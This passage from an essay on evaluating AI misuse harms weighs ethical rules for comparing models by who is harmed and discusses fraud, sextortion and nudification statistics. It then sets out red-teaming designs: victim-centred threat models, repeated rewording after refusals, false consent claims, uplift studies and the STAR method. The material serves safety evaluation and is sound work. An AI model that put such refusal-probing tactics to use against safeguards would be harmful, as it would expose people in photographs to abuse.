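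The FBI notes that investment losses of all kinds exceeded $8 billion and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the figures show only that most complaints about investment fraud did not mention AI. People aged 60 and over mentioned AI in 1.6 per cent of their complaints, compared with 2.4 per cent of the rest. Scammers may use AI less often against older people, or older people may be less likely to notice it.

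The breakdown by crime is also incomplete. The FBI reports 22,364 AI-related complaints and says each has one crime type, but the listed types add up to 13,496. About 40 per cent of the complaints are therefore missing from the list, along with 11 per cent of the losses. The true numbers for harassment and extortion could be considerably higher than published.

Neither the surveys nor the complaint figures link the harm to a particular AI model. Victims of voice cloning can't tell which company's software produced the voice, and a scammer may have used one model to write the script and another to generate the voice. If losses among older people fell next year, these figures wouldn't show whether a developer's safeguards had worked, scammers had switched to another model, or banks had blocked more payments.

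## How to weight harms by who receives them

The FBI's sextortion figures show people over 60 as the worst-hit group when measured by money lost, and people in their twenties when measured by complaints. Using either measure involves a judgement about how much one person's harm counts against another's. A developer who chooses between two models makes the same kind of judgement, even if nobody at the company states it.

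The invented Models X and Y show where the judgement matters. X fulfils 25.5 per cent of requests to harm one group and 0.5 per cent of the rest, while Y fulfils 2 per cent of both. If 200 of every 10,000 real attempts target the group, these are the attempts that succeed:

| | Against the group | Against everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 51 | 49 | 100 |
| Model Y | 4 | 196 | 200 |

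Choosing X spares people outside the group 147 successful attempts and costs the group 47.

### Five rules for choosing between models

The simplest rule counts every success equally:

total = sum over all groups of (attempts × compliance rate)

This rule favours X, by 100 to 200. It treats everyone's harm as equally important, and it gives the developer no weights to adjust in favour of its own model. But it counts a rude joke the same as a plan for stalking someone.

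A developer can correct that by weighting each success by its severity:

weighted total = sum over all groups of (attempts × compliance rate × severity weight)

The severity weight is the average harm from a success against that group, divided by the average harm from a success against anyone else. People object to misuse because it harms its victims, so a measure of misuse should reflect how much harm it does. With a weight of 2, X still has the lower harm total, at 151 to Y's 204, but with a weight of 5, Y has the lower total, at 216 to X's 304.

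Two people can also suffer equally large harms when one of them was already much worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in the essay *Equality or Priority?*, sets out what he calls the Priority View, usually known as prioritarianism. It holds that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it is. Parfit compares this with the familiar point that an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one. On the Priority View, well-being works the same way, so an extra unit of it matters less, morally, to someone who already has plenty. Parfit gives no formula, but economists often write the idea like this:

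moral cost of a harm = *g*(well-being before) − *g*(well-being after)

Here *g* is a function that rises more and more slowly, such as a square root. Suppose a harm takes 9 points of well-being from each of two people. Using the square root, the weighted loss is 10 − 9.54, or 0.46, for someone who starts at 100, and 5 − 4, or 1, for someone who starts at 25, which is about 2.2 times as much. If everyone in the targeted group started at 25 and everyone else at 100, X would still win. If each success also took 50% more from members of the group (13.5 points), their weighted loss would be about 3.5 times as much as other people's, and Y would win.

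This extra weight is added to the severity weight. If a fraudster takes 3,000 pounds each from a poor man and a rich man, the poor man probably loses more well-being, and the severity weight already counts that larger loss.

The argument for priority is that helping someone in a desperate state seems more urgent than helping someone comfortable, even when the comfortable person would gain slightly more. Priority also avoids a mistake developers could easily make if they tried to equalise protection. A developer could close the gap between X's rates by letting X fulfil 25.5 per cent of requests to harm people in any group, which would make nobody safer. Parfit's Levelling Down Objection is that anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to call such a change an improvement in one respect. A prioritarian doesn't, because the Priority View concerns how badly off people are, not how they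 compare with others. The gap between groups is therefore useful as a warning sign, but minimising it is a poor goal.

The Priority View leaves open who counts as worse off. If the weight given to a harm depends on how the victim's life goes as a whole, a government minister depicted in fake pornography may get less weight than a poor man who is insulted. If it depends on how the victim is doing at the time, she may get more. Parfit also leaves it to judgement how much priority the worse off should get.

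Another rule looks only at the worst-group rate, the compliance rate for the group for which it is highest:

worst-group rate = maximum over all groups of the compliance rate

The rule resembles the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, so called because it maximises the minimum. Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what position they would have in it, and argued that they would judge each set of rules by how it treated the worst off.

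Machine-learning researchers use the same mathematics to train models. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a model to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities. Its accuracy was 94.8 per cent on average but only 41.1 per cent for the worst combination of hair colour and sex. They then used group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to reduce its error on whichever group it currently handles worst. This didn't help at first, because the model had memorised the training photographs and already scored almost perfectly on every group in them. When they also stopped the training early, accuracy for the worst group rose to 88.3 per cent, while average accuracy fell by three points to 91.8 per cent.

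The strongest argument for the worst-group rate is that it doesn't depend on how attempts are divided among groups. An average can't exceed the highest rate in it, so Y's overall rate cannot go above 2 per cent whoever misusers target, while X's could reach 25.5 per cent. A developer who doesn't know how many attempts target each group can still rely on these limits, provided the rates are right.

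The rule fits Rawls only loosely, because he was concerned with the least advantaged people, and the group with the highest compliance rate may be fairly well off. A developer who applied the rule to the matched-prompt tests of nationalities would start by protecting Americans, Canadians and French people. Harm per person would better identify the worst-affected group, but a developer cannot calculate it from benchmarks alone.

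Maximin also gives no weight to anyone except the worst off. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy. The second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under maximin, the second patient gets the drug because he is worse off, although it would do the first far more good. This case is an objection to maximin as a standard of fairness. Harsanyi also argues that anyone who applied maximin to their own choices would never cross a street, but that objection applies only to maximin as a rule for making choices under uncertainty, which Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, distinguishes from the standard of fairness.

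Misuse evaluations can produce the same result. Suppose Model V fulfils 2.1 per cent of requests to harm the group and none to harm anyone else. Y is better than V by the worst-group rate. But Y allows 196 successful attempts against everyone else, where V allows none, and only 0.2 fewer against the group.

A maximum rate for every group avoids this:

choose the model with the lowest total among those whose compliance rate is at most *c* for every group

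With *c* at 5 per cent, X fails, V and Y pass, and V is the better choice because its total is lower. The limit guarantees each group some protection without giving any group absolute priority. Developers already set such limits for other risks, as xAI did for restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The weakness is that someone has to choose the number. A limit of 30 per cent would pass X, while a limit of 1 per cent would fail both X and Y, so the developer would have to improve one of them or delay the release.

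Here is how the rules judge X and Y when the group receives 2 per cent of attempts:

| Rule | Model X | Model Y | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every success counts equally | 100 | 200 | X |
| Severity weight of 2 for the group | 151 | 204 | X |
| Severity weight of 5 for the group | 304 | 216 | Y |
| Priority for the worse off, equal losses | 160 | 205 | X |
| Priority, with losses half as large again | 227 | 210 | Y |
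| Worst-group rate | 25.5% | 2% | Y |
| Limit of 5% for every group | Fails | Passes | Y |

### The break-even weight

Equal counting, severity and priority all come down to how much a success against the group counts relative to any other success. A developer can therefore calculate the weight at which the two models tie:

break-even weight = extra successes outside the group with Y ÷ extra successes against the group with X

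For X and Y this is 147 ÷ 47, or about 3.1. Anyone who gives a success against the group a lower weight than that should prefer X, and anyone who gives it a higher weight should prefer Y.

People who disagree about weights can use this number to check whether their disagreement affects the choice. Suppose a developer would weight the group's harm at 5 and a charity for stalking victims would weight it at 20. Both should choose Y, so they don't need to settle which weight is right. Two people who favoured weights of 1 and 2 would both choose X.

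The break-even weight depends heavily on the share of attempts that target the group:

| Share of attempts aimed at the group | Break-even weight |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12.7 |
| 1% | 6.3 |
| 2% | 3.1 |
| 6% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.6 |

If the share were 0.5 per cent, the developer and the charity would disagree about which model to choose. But they might do better to find out the real share first, since at 2 per cent they would agree again. At 10 per cent, only someone who gave the group's harm little more than half the weight of anyone else's would choose X.

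The compliance rates are uncertain too. X's rate for the group comes from 51 successes in 200 prompts, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 20 to 32 per cent. That interval alone allows a break-even weight from about 2.5 to 4.1, and uncertainty in the other rates would widen the range. The two models are therefore too close to call at a weight of 3, which falls within the range, but a weight of 20 is far enough above it that the uncertainty shouldn't change which model comes out better.

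If one model has a lower compliance rate for every group, no break-even weight exists, because that model has the lower weighted average under any positive weights. When the models' ranking varies across several groups, a single break-even weight is not enough. A developer could report a break-even weight for each group while holding the other weights at 1, but this would miss cases where moderate weights on two groups together change which model has the lower average.

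### Whether many small harms can outweigh a grave one

All these totals assume that harms to different people can be added together. Suppose each of X's 47 extra successes helps a stalker find a woman who has moved house, and the 147 successes it prevents are one-line insults. Counting each stalking case as 1,000 times as severe as an insult would easily favour Y. But with any finite weight, X would have the lower total harm if it prevented enough insults. Some philosophers think that no number of insults should outweigh the harm to these women.

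In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) rejects adding up harms across people. He imagines having a drug that could save either David, who needs all of it, or five others, who each need a fifth. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance, even if there were fifty people on the other side. Most people would save the five because they think five deaths are worse than one, but Taurek says David could ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose a life, as David would, and none of them would lose more because four others die too. Taurek applies the same reasoning to pain, since nobody in a crowd of people with minor headaches suffers a migraine.

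Taurek offers little support to people who want more weight on the targeted group. If all successes were equally harmful, he would not see the numbers as a reason to choose X or Y. He also declines to argue that one must always spare the person who faces the greater pain.

Taurek does allow that public officials may be different. In his example, a volcano is erupting and a Coast Guard captain with one ship must decide whether to evacuate many people from the north of an island or a few from the south. Taurek accepts that the captain may have a duty to go north, because the ship belongs to all the islanders equally and the captain must follow a policy they could agree to. Islanders who don't know where they will be during an eruption have good reason to agree on saving the larger number. But a woman in a group that X protects badly already knows she is in the smaller group, so a regulator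 would need some other argument to defend X to her.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies that Taurek already accepts the idea he says he cannot understand, that of a sum of suffering. One person could sensibly decide that having fifty minor headaches would be worse than having a migraine, because the headaches would involve more suffering in total. If fifty people had one headache each, there would be about as much suffering as if one person had all fifty. No single person would feel all of it, but someone who has fifty headaches doesn't feel them all at once either.

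T. M. Scanlon takes a position between these two in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his theory holds that an act is wrong if any principle allowing it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. People can object only on their own behalf, so they cannot add their complaints together. In Scanlon's best-known example, equipment has fallen on Jones in a television transmitter room and is giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt its broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon concludes that it should do so however many people are watching, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as Jones's. Bertram (2006), in the blog post *Philosophers and the World Cup*, doubts that most people would agree.

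Unlike Taurek, Scanlon thinks the number of people should decide between equally serious claims. If one swimmer is stranded on one rock and five on another, the lone swimmer's claim balances the claim of one of the five. Tossing a coin to decide whom to save would treat the other four as if they weren't there. By this reasoning, X is better when all successes are equally harmful, because 47 of the 147 people it spares balance the 47 it exposes, leaving 100 more people spared. When the harms to the group are far more serious, Y is better, however many insults X would prevent.

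Parfit's counterexamples challenge this. One, described in the encyclopedia, is a choice between letting one person suffer agony for a hundred years and letting a million people each suffer it for one day less than a hundred years. The single person has the greatest complaint, yet it seems much worse to abandon the million. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit suggests that people who protect one victim from a grave harm may be giving priority to whoever would end up worst off. He asks whether we should save one person with arthritis from going blind or save any number of blind people from getting arthritis. The first person faces the greater harm, but without help all of them would end up both blind and arthritic. Anyone who would help the blind people if there were enough of them does not believe that small harms never add up. This is an argument for the Priority View, which allows harms to be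 added together and gives extra weight to the worse off.

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that if many small harms can together outweigh one slightly larger harm, then enough small harms can outweigh any harm. Most people agree that enough mild ankle sprains are worse than one broken ankle, and that enough mild headaches are worse than one sprain. Norcross extends this chain through increasingly severe injuries up to death. If every link holds, and if "worse than" carries over from one link to the next, then some number of headaches is worse than a death.

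Norcross thinks people already live by this conclusion. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would save many American lives, but few people think the government is obliged to impose one, even though the only benefit of driving faster is convenience. Norcross points out that the dead include people who did not choose the risk, such as pedestrians, children, and people who never go near a car but die of the extra pollution. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, gives a second argument for the same conclusion. One death is better than giving five million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying, which would kill five of them on average. But most people would accept a one-in-a-million risk of death to avoid a day-long headache. So one death is also better than five million such headaches.

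This argument matters for AI because releasing a chatbot resembles setting a speed limit. Millions of people get a little help with their emails, and a few get help with stalking. If small benefits could never outweigh a grave harm, it would be hard to justify releasing any capable model. The stalking victim is like Norcross's pedestrian, since she bears the risk without choosing it and perhaps without ever using the product.

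Many philosophers now defend a compromise, often called limited aggregation, in which harms add up only against harms of roughly similar seriousness. Saving enough people's legs could outweigh saving one life, but preventing any number of headaches could not. This fits most people's intuitions about both Jones and the swimmers, but its defenders must explain what goes wrong in Norcross's chain, where every harm is close in seriousness to the next. The dispute remains open. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, offers a new solution and quotes Scanlon's later admission that he was "under no illusion" about having solved the problem.

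A developer can publish useful results without settling this question. If the harms on both sides are of the same kind, Scanlon and Norcross both allow the number of people harmed to determine which outcome is worse, and the break-even weight is informative. If the harms differ greatly, the developer should say which kinds are on each side. A reader who thinks no number of insults can outweigh a case of stalking can then ignore the break-even weight of 3.1 and choose Y.

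### Objections to weighting by group

Harms should get more weight when they are more severe or the victim is more vulnerable, not because of the victim's identity itself. Someone who loses her home to a scam suffers the same loss whatever her religion, and weighting by age group would treat a wealthy, well-supported woman of eighty the same as an isolated one with no savings. Testers should use a group's identity in weighting only as a proxy for severity or vulnerability they cannot observe directly, and should replace it when they have better data on victims. They should still calculate compliance rates by identity, because a model can respond differently to a request that contains the word "Muslim" whether or not the victim is vulnerable.

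Weights may seem to violate equal treatment even when they are based on vulnerability. If two women receive the same threat, a company that counts one of them three times seems to value her three times as much. A prioritarian would answer that the weight belongs to the harm and that anyone in the same situation would get it. Giving each success a weight of 1 isn't perfectly equal either, because it does nothing about X's much weaker protection of the group. People who distrust unequal weights but want equal protection have a good reason to prefer setting the same maximum rate for every group.

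The worst-group rate can be high by chance when testers use few prompts per group. Suppose a model fulfils 2 per cent of requests to harm each of 20 groups, and testers send it 20 prompts about each. There is about a 71 per cent chance that at least one group will show a rate of 10 per cent or more. The testers would then be likely to report that the model fails some group badly, and they would probably name a different group if they repeated the test. With 200 prompts per group, a result that high would almost never occur by chance.

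Testers could pull the rates for small groups towards the overall average, which reduces false alarms but can also hide a real problem. Sagawa and colleagues instead made training pay more attention to small groups, after an experiment in which accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and testing for the smallest group but by only 1.0 point for the largest. They added a penalty to each group's training error, equal to a constant divided by the square root of the group's size. A misuse evaluation could similarly judge each group by the upper end of the confidence interval for its rate of harmful responses. To pass a 5 per cent limit, a model would then need to be tested on at least 59 independent prompts about a group, and with only 59 it would have to refuse them all. This would give developers a reason to write more prompts about neglected groups, whereas judging by the observed rate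 rewards having few.

The worst-group rate treats a failure that exposes 200 people the same as one that exposes 20 million, and more data would not fix this. Harsanyi's criticism is decisive here if a developer uses the rate as its only rule. It is much weaker if the developer sets a limit that every group must meet, because the developer still uses total harm to choose among the models that pass.

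Any list of groups will leave people out. A list of religions and nationalities, for example, has no category for a man's former wife. The method of Sagawa and colleagues protects only the groups on its list, and it requires a group label on every training example. Combined identities need separate rates, as the matched-prompt tests showed, but ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations. Protecting against every conceivable mix of people avoids the need for a list, but Sagawa and colleagues warn that it can prepare a model for worst cases that would never happen. A developer can add groups defined by situation, such as former partners and journalists, and report a separate rate for prompts that fit no group. It should also keep the aggregate rate, which at least counts everyone in the test set.

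People who worry most about catastrophe object that an engineered pandemic would threaten every group, including those that suffer most from harassment. If a model created even a one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths, the expected toll would be 1,000 people. By this reasoning, a developer with one team of testers might protect women better by assigning the whole team to test for biological weapons risks.

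If a developer had to choose between its only test for help with such weapons and a breakdown of its harassment results by target, it should choose the weapons test. But developers seldom face that choice, since recording the target of existing prompts takes little time. They should instead compare what the next week of work on each would achieve. A team that has tested biology for months may learn more from a week on harassment than from another week on biology. The argument from expected deaths also depends on adding up small chances of harm across many people. Anyone who accepts that reasoning has to count frequent smaller harms in the same way, and these are already happening.

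### Who should set the weights

Developers know their models best and can act before a release, but they also have a stake in the results. A company that picked its weights after seeing the results could choose weights that made its new model look better than the last. Publishing the weights before testing would prevent this, and publishing the break-even weights, at which the two models come out equally harmful, would let outsiders compare the models using their own weights.

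Regulators have a better claim to decide for everyone, for much the same reason that the Coast Guard captain has to follow a policy the islanders could accept. But some governments are also targets of misuse, and a government that could set severity weights might assign a very high weight to mockery of its leaders.

Victims know most about how bad their harm is, which is a good reason to build severity scales from their reports, as Voce and Morgan did. But victims are less able to compare their harm with kinds they have never experienced. A consultation will also mostly reach groups that already have an organisation to speak for them, and will miss people such as teenagers who have told nobody about sextortion.

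One way to limit self-interest is to ask people to choose weights as though they did not know which group they belonged to, as in Rawls's thought experiment. This would still not produce one answer, as Harsanyi used the same device before Rawls and reached a different conclusion. If you assume an equal chance of being anyone and want the least expected harm, you will choose X when the group receives 2 per cent of attempts and all successes are equally harmful. If you care only about the worst position you could end up in, you will choose Y.

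A sensible approach would be for victims to report how severe each harm is, a public body to set the limit and any extra priority for the worse off, and developers to publish the rates. That way, nobody would have to trust a company to judge how much its own product's victims should count.

### What can be measured

Financial losses are the easiest to measure. Surveying victims about their losses as a share of savings or annual income would show more of the difference in severity than the FBI's dollar totals do.

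Time is nearly as easy to measure. Victims can estimate how many hours they spent getting images taken down, replacing bank cards or giving statements to the police, and how many days of work they missed. Counting this time would capture more of the harm to teenagers, who have little money to lose but can still spend three months trying to remove a picture.

Researchers can measure harm to health with standard questionnaires on anxiety, depression and sleep, ideally with a comparison group, because people who were already unwell may be more likely to become victims. Health economists convert such answers into quality-adjusted life years, which put years of poor health and years of life lost on one scale. Self-reports can understate harm that people have grown used to. A woman who has received threats every week for ten years may describe the latest one as nothing unusual, and a severity weight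 based on her answer would count it as minor.

Withdrawal from public life is harder to measure but matters for politicians, journalists and activists. Researchers could compare targeted members of parliament with similar colleagues on how often they stand for re-election, hold public meetings or post online. They could start with the lists of politicians that Shultz and colleagues used in their searches. This comparison would also capture a loss to bystanders, since voters lose a candidate when she decides not to stand.

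Adding these measures together requires another set of weights, and no survey can establish how many hours of lost sleep equal a lost election. The measures can also miss a wrong entirely. A woman who never learns that a colleague made a fake nude of her may lose no money, time or sleep, and may keep speaking in public as before. She would then score zero on all four measures, although most people would say that he wronged her.

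## How to design and report tests that show concentrated harm

In its published tests, xAI never asked Grok to edit a photograph, so more prompts of the same kind would not have revealed that Grok would undress people in photographs. Testers are less likely to miss such an abuse if, before writing prompts, they describe a person who could be harmed and how someone would harm her. Security engineers call this kind of description a threat model.

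### A threat model that starts from the victim

Suppose someone copies a colleague's portrait from her employer's website into an AI image editor and asks for a nude version. To turn this into a test, designers must specify who is attacked, by whom, with what material, through which product feature and how often. They also need to know what AI adds to the tools the attacker already has.

The woman is a private person, so a safeguard that recognises famous faces does not protect her. The test therefore needs photographs of ordinary people, which adult volunteers can provide. The woman's colleague has no technical skill but is willing to lie, so the test should also include false claims of consent, such as a user claiming to be the person in the picture.

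He has a single picture of her, fully clothed. Other attackers will have a holiday snapshot or a face cropped from a team photograph, and an image editor may handle these differently. The volunteers' pictures should vary in the same ways.

Testers should use the finished product, because the same model can behave differently behind different features, as Claude Fable 5.1 did on the API and the consumer site. The feature also affects the damage, since an editor that returns a picture privately lets the user decide whether to share it, whereas a reply from Grok on X was public immediately.

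Someone who sees his target every day can keep trying. Testers could allow ten tries per photograph, reword the request after each refusal, and record whether any try succeeds. They should also check whether the product suspends an account after repeated tries.

Much of this threat model also fits a schoolboy who uploads a picture of a classmate. *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse*, from the IWF, a British charity that works to remove child abuse imagery, describes hundreds of under-18s who reported sexual images of themselves that they said were faked or manipulated. But testers can't simply run the same test with a child's photograph, because a successful attempt could produce an illegal image.

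### What the editor adds to existing tools

The colleague could already have used ordinary photo software or a nudification app. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring harmful capability uplift, the extra ability to do harm that a model gives people beyond what they could do anyway:

uplift ratio = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people with their usual tools

One recommended design has at least three conditions: people with their usual tools, AI alone, and people working with AI. Comparing the last two shows whether the person contributes anything or merely passes on the model's output.

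Researchers can't ask volunteers to make fake nudes, so they need a harmless proxy task, such as putting a consenting adult convincingly into a spacesuit. Vaccaro and colleagues would first check that success on a proxy predicts success on similar tasks. Success with spacesuits might not carry over to nudes, because an image editor's safeguards might block nudity but allow spacesuits. The proxy measures how much skill the tool replaces, so researchers need a separate refusal test to measure the safeguards.

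Suppose 2 in 100 beginners can make a convincing picture in ten minutes with photo software, and 90 in 100 can do it with the new editor, an uplift ratio of 45. If 85 in 100 can do it with an AI tool already on the market, the ratio compared with that tool is only about 1.06. A developer could publish the second ratio and argue that its editor adds almost nothing, so any report of uplift should name the tools used for comparison.

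The editor could still increase harm at a ratio of 1, because uplift measures what people achieve once they try, and a convenient feature can increase the number who try. Someone who would never look for a nudification app may still press a button under a colleague's photograph, as the surge on X suggests. A developer could estimate this effect by releasing the editor to a small share of users and counting abusive requests before offering it to everyone.

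### STAR: spreading tests across targets

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method for covering many targets evenly. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, collected 8,360 conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot break its content rules. Testers who choose their own attacks tend to drift towards familiar or easy ones, so STAR generates instructions for them with up to five parameters: the rule to break, how aggressively to try, the kind of use to imitate, a topic of the tester's choice and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target. STAR picks the groups at random from a list of races and genders, alone or combined, so one tester might target Asian people and another Hispanic women.

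Weidinger and colleagues had two annotators rate each conversation on a four-point scale and explain their ratings. For attacks on a demographic group, the design called for annotators from that group, who were likely to know the insults best. If the two ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. The researchers kept all three ratings, whereas a majority vote would have discarded the minority view.

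Members of the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50 per cent of conversations, compared with 41 per cent for other annotators. For the stereotype rule, the rates were 44 and 41 per cent, a gap that chance could explain. The paper gives the other annotators' combined rate for the two rules as 30 per cent in one place and 39 per cent in another. Neither figure can be an average of their separate rates, which are both 41 per cent.

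Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often cited a refusal or disclaimer as a reason to pass an answer. This suggests that a panel of outsiders can make a model look safer for a group than its members would find it, though it doesn't prove that the members were right each time. Whether attackers belonged to the targeted group made no significant difference to their success, so a team that can match only some of its staff to the group should start with the annotators.

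The chatbot's failure rates did not differ significantly by race or gender alone, but they did differ by the combination of the two. Exploratory tests found more hateful or stereotyped output about some groups of non-White women.

STAR has limits as a model for other tests. The conversations were all in English, and Weidinger and colleagues could not recruit enough non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men. Agreement between annotators was moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

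Even coverage in a test can also differ from real use. About a quarter of a sample of STAR conversations fell into a cluster about gender bias and women, compared with 2 per cent of real conversations that users had flagged as undesirable. The flagged conversations are no better a guide to misuse, because users who ask for abusive content and get it have no reason to flag it. Testers therefore have to assume how common each kind of misuse attempt is, and they should publish that assumption with the results.

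### A table for reporting the results

The invented results below are for a test of an image editor. For each group of adult volunteers, testers made 400 requests to undress the person in a photograph and 400 harmless requests, such as changing the background.

| People in the photographs | Assumed share of real attempts | Abusive requests fulfilled | Compliance rate | 95% interval | Harmless requests declined |
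|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 60% | 24 of 400 | 6.0% | 4.1–8.8% | 8% |
| Women 30 and over | 20% | 8 of 400 | 2.0% | 1.0–3.9% | 4% |
| Men under 30 | 10% | 4 of 400 | 1.0% | 0.4–2.5% | 2% |
| Men 30 and over | 10% | 4 of 400 | 1.0% | 0.4–2.5% | 2% |
| Everyone, as tested | – | 40 of 1,600 | 2.5% | 1.8–3.4% | 4% |
| Everyone, with the assumed mix | 100% | – | 4.2% | 2.8–5.6% | – |
| Worst group: women under 30 | – | 24 of 400 | 6.0% | 4.1–8.8% | 8% |

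A developer that published only the usual average would report 2.5 per cent. The assumed mix raises this to 4.2 per cent because it gives women four-fifths of the attempts, as in the Grok studies. The split by age is closer to guesswork. Readers with better data can recalculate with their own shares, and the overall rate will stay between 1 and 6 per cent whatever shares they use.

The last column affects the remedy. This editor fulfils more abusive requests about young women than about any other group, and it also declines more harmless ones. Simply making it stricter with their photographs would protect some women from colleagues but stop others from editing their own pictures. The developer needs to make the editor better at telling abusive requests from harmless ones.

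Notes to the table should state which feature the testers used, how many tries each request allowed, and how often the judge was wrong for each group. They should also give the number of distinct photographs and wordings, since counting repeated versions of one request as independent makes the intervals too narrow. The developer should choose the groups and the assumed mix before seeing any results. Readers can then apply their own severity weights.

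### Why a gap needs an explanation, and equal rates do too

The gap between 6 per cent for younger women and 2 per cent for older women could have more than one explanation. The younger volunteers may have supplied more beach photographs, and the editor may alter swimwear more readily than office clothes, whoever is wearing them. Or the editor may protect younger women less well even when the clothes are the same.

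*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) uses causal diagrams to work out which performance gaps between groups to expect. It studies models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient will fall ill. Even the best possible model will usually perform differently for two groups if the groups differ. If they differ only in the information the model uses, the gap should disappear when people with the same information are compared.

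For the image editor, testers could compare only photographs with similar clothing, or correct for the mix of clothing as in the earlier example of blatant and subtle prompts. If the gap disappeared, clothing would be a likely explanation, but young women would still be more exposed if they have more beach pictures online. A report should include both rates, because the adjusted rate helps engineers find the fault and the unadjusted rate is closer to what the women face, provided the volunteers' photographs are typical.

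Equal rates can mislead as well. Suppose a filter catches 90 per cent of abusive edits and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of harmless ones, whoever is in the picture. Suppose also that 10 per cent of edits to pictures of women are abusive, compared with 1 per cent for men:

| Per 1,000 edits | Pictures of women | Pictures of men |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive requests | 100 | 10 |
| Abusive requests that get through | 10 | 1 |
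| Harmless requests blocked | 18 | About 20 |
| Share of blocked requests that were abusive | 83% | 31% |

The filter is equally accurate for both sexes, yet ten times as much abuse of women gets through. Someone who looked only at the last row could make the opposite mistake and conclude that the filter is unfair to people who edit pictures of men. The difference in that row arises only because abuse of men is rarer, a situation Pfohl and colleagues call label shift. With this filter, the developer could make the two percentages match only by letting through more abuse of men or blocking more harmless pictures of women.

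The way testers collect their data can also hide a gap between groups. For example, an old filter might catch 90 of 100 abusive requests about one minority but only 50 of 100 about another, because it misses coded insults. If a developer builds a new test from the requests the filter caught, and a new model refuses exactly those requests, the model scores 100 per cent for both groups, although its true refusal rates are 90 and 50 per cent. Reweighting the test set cannot correct this, because the missed requests are not in it. Pfohl and colleagues warn that comparisons between groups may be invalid when the data are unrepresentative, unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about how the bias arose.

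Their proofs apply more directly to a filter that gives a yes-or-no result than to a chatbot that writes an answer. Before comparing groups on either system, testers should write down why they expect the requests about each group to differ.

### Realistic threats and abstract bias

Researchers at Scale, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that tests already focus too much on abstract social bias. They accept that biased output matters, but they see greater risk in products that people can exploit to manipulate users, leak private data or commit fraud. They want testers to work from safety rules written for each product, imitate what motivated attackers would do, and examine the whole system, including its tools and monitoring.

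Much of this criticism is fair. A request for a joke about Taoists reveals little about how people will misuse an image editor. But the man who uploads his colleague's portrait is the kind of threat Scale's researchers want tested, because he has a motive, uses a real feature and does concrete harm. The FBI's figures on older people suggest that fraud also harms some groups more than others. Recording who is targeted makes a realistic test more informative without making it less realistic.

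The two approaches still differ over how to find threats. A developer that tests only against its own product rules will miss any harm those rules omit, as xAI's list of crimes omitted sexual images of adults. Ranking threats by total damage would also push harms to small groups down the list. Running matched prompts about many groups is an easy way to look for gaps that nobody predicted. When a developer finds one, it can build a realistic test around it.

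### Testing for sexual images of children

Testers can't freely try to generate sexual images of children, because making or possessing them can be a crime even when the purpose is safety. In November 2025 the British government proposed amending the bill that became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* to let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to run such tests.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, bans AI systems that generate child abuse material. The ban does not prevent red-teaming for compliance where national law provides a "without right" defence, which covers certain legitimate activities. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, an international network of reporting hotlines, describes this defence as limited. Because the defence depends on national law, a company should not assume that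 a test permitted in one member state is permitted in another.

Testers without authorisation could, with legal advice, check part of the system by sending written requests to the filter while the image generator is disconnected and recording which ones it lets through. This would not test any filter that inspects finished images. Good results for adult volunteers would not substitute for that test, because a safeguard may misjudge a teenager's age.

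### What the EU ban requires

The EU's ban on nudification tools began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. Breaking it can cost a company up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The ban covers systems intended to make non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material. It also covers other image tools if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

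According to the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A provider would presumably need test results to show this. But the preamble's account of the ban does not require results by group, so one overall failure rate might be enough. That omission is strange because the same preamble describes the abuse as harming women in particular. The Commission could still recommend a breakdown by sex in its guidelines, whose draft is open for comment until 8 January 2027.

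An older law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer. Shultz and colleagues point out that it requires only very large platforms and search engines to assess risks that include gender-based violence. The 200 sites they searched for politicians are too small to have this duty. Assessing such a risk is also not the same as publishing a compliance rate for each group of targets.

The ban is narrower than the abuse on X. It applies to realistic images that expose intimate parts or show sexual activity. An edit that puts a colleague in an ordinary bikini would probably fall outside it, though other laws might apply. A developer that tested only for compliance with the ban could therefore report a violation rate near zero while its image editor put thousands of women in swimwear.

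Enforcement may be uneven at first. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had raised concerns about Belgium, Austria and Croatia, which lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban.

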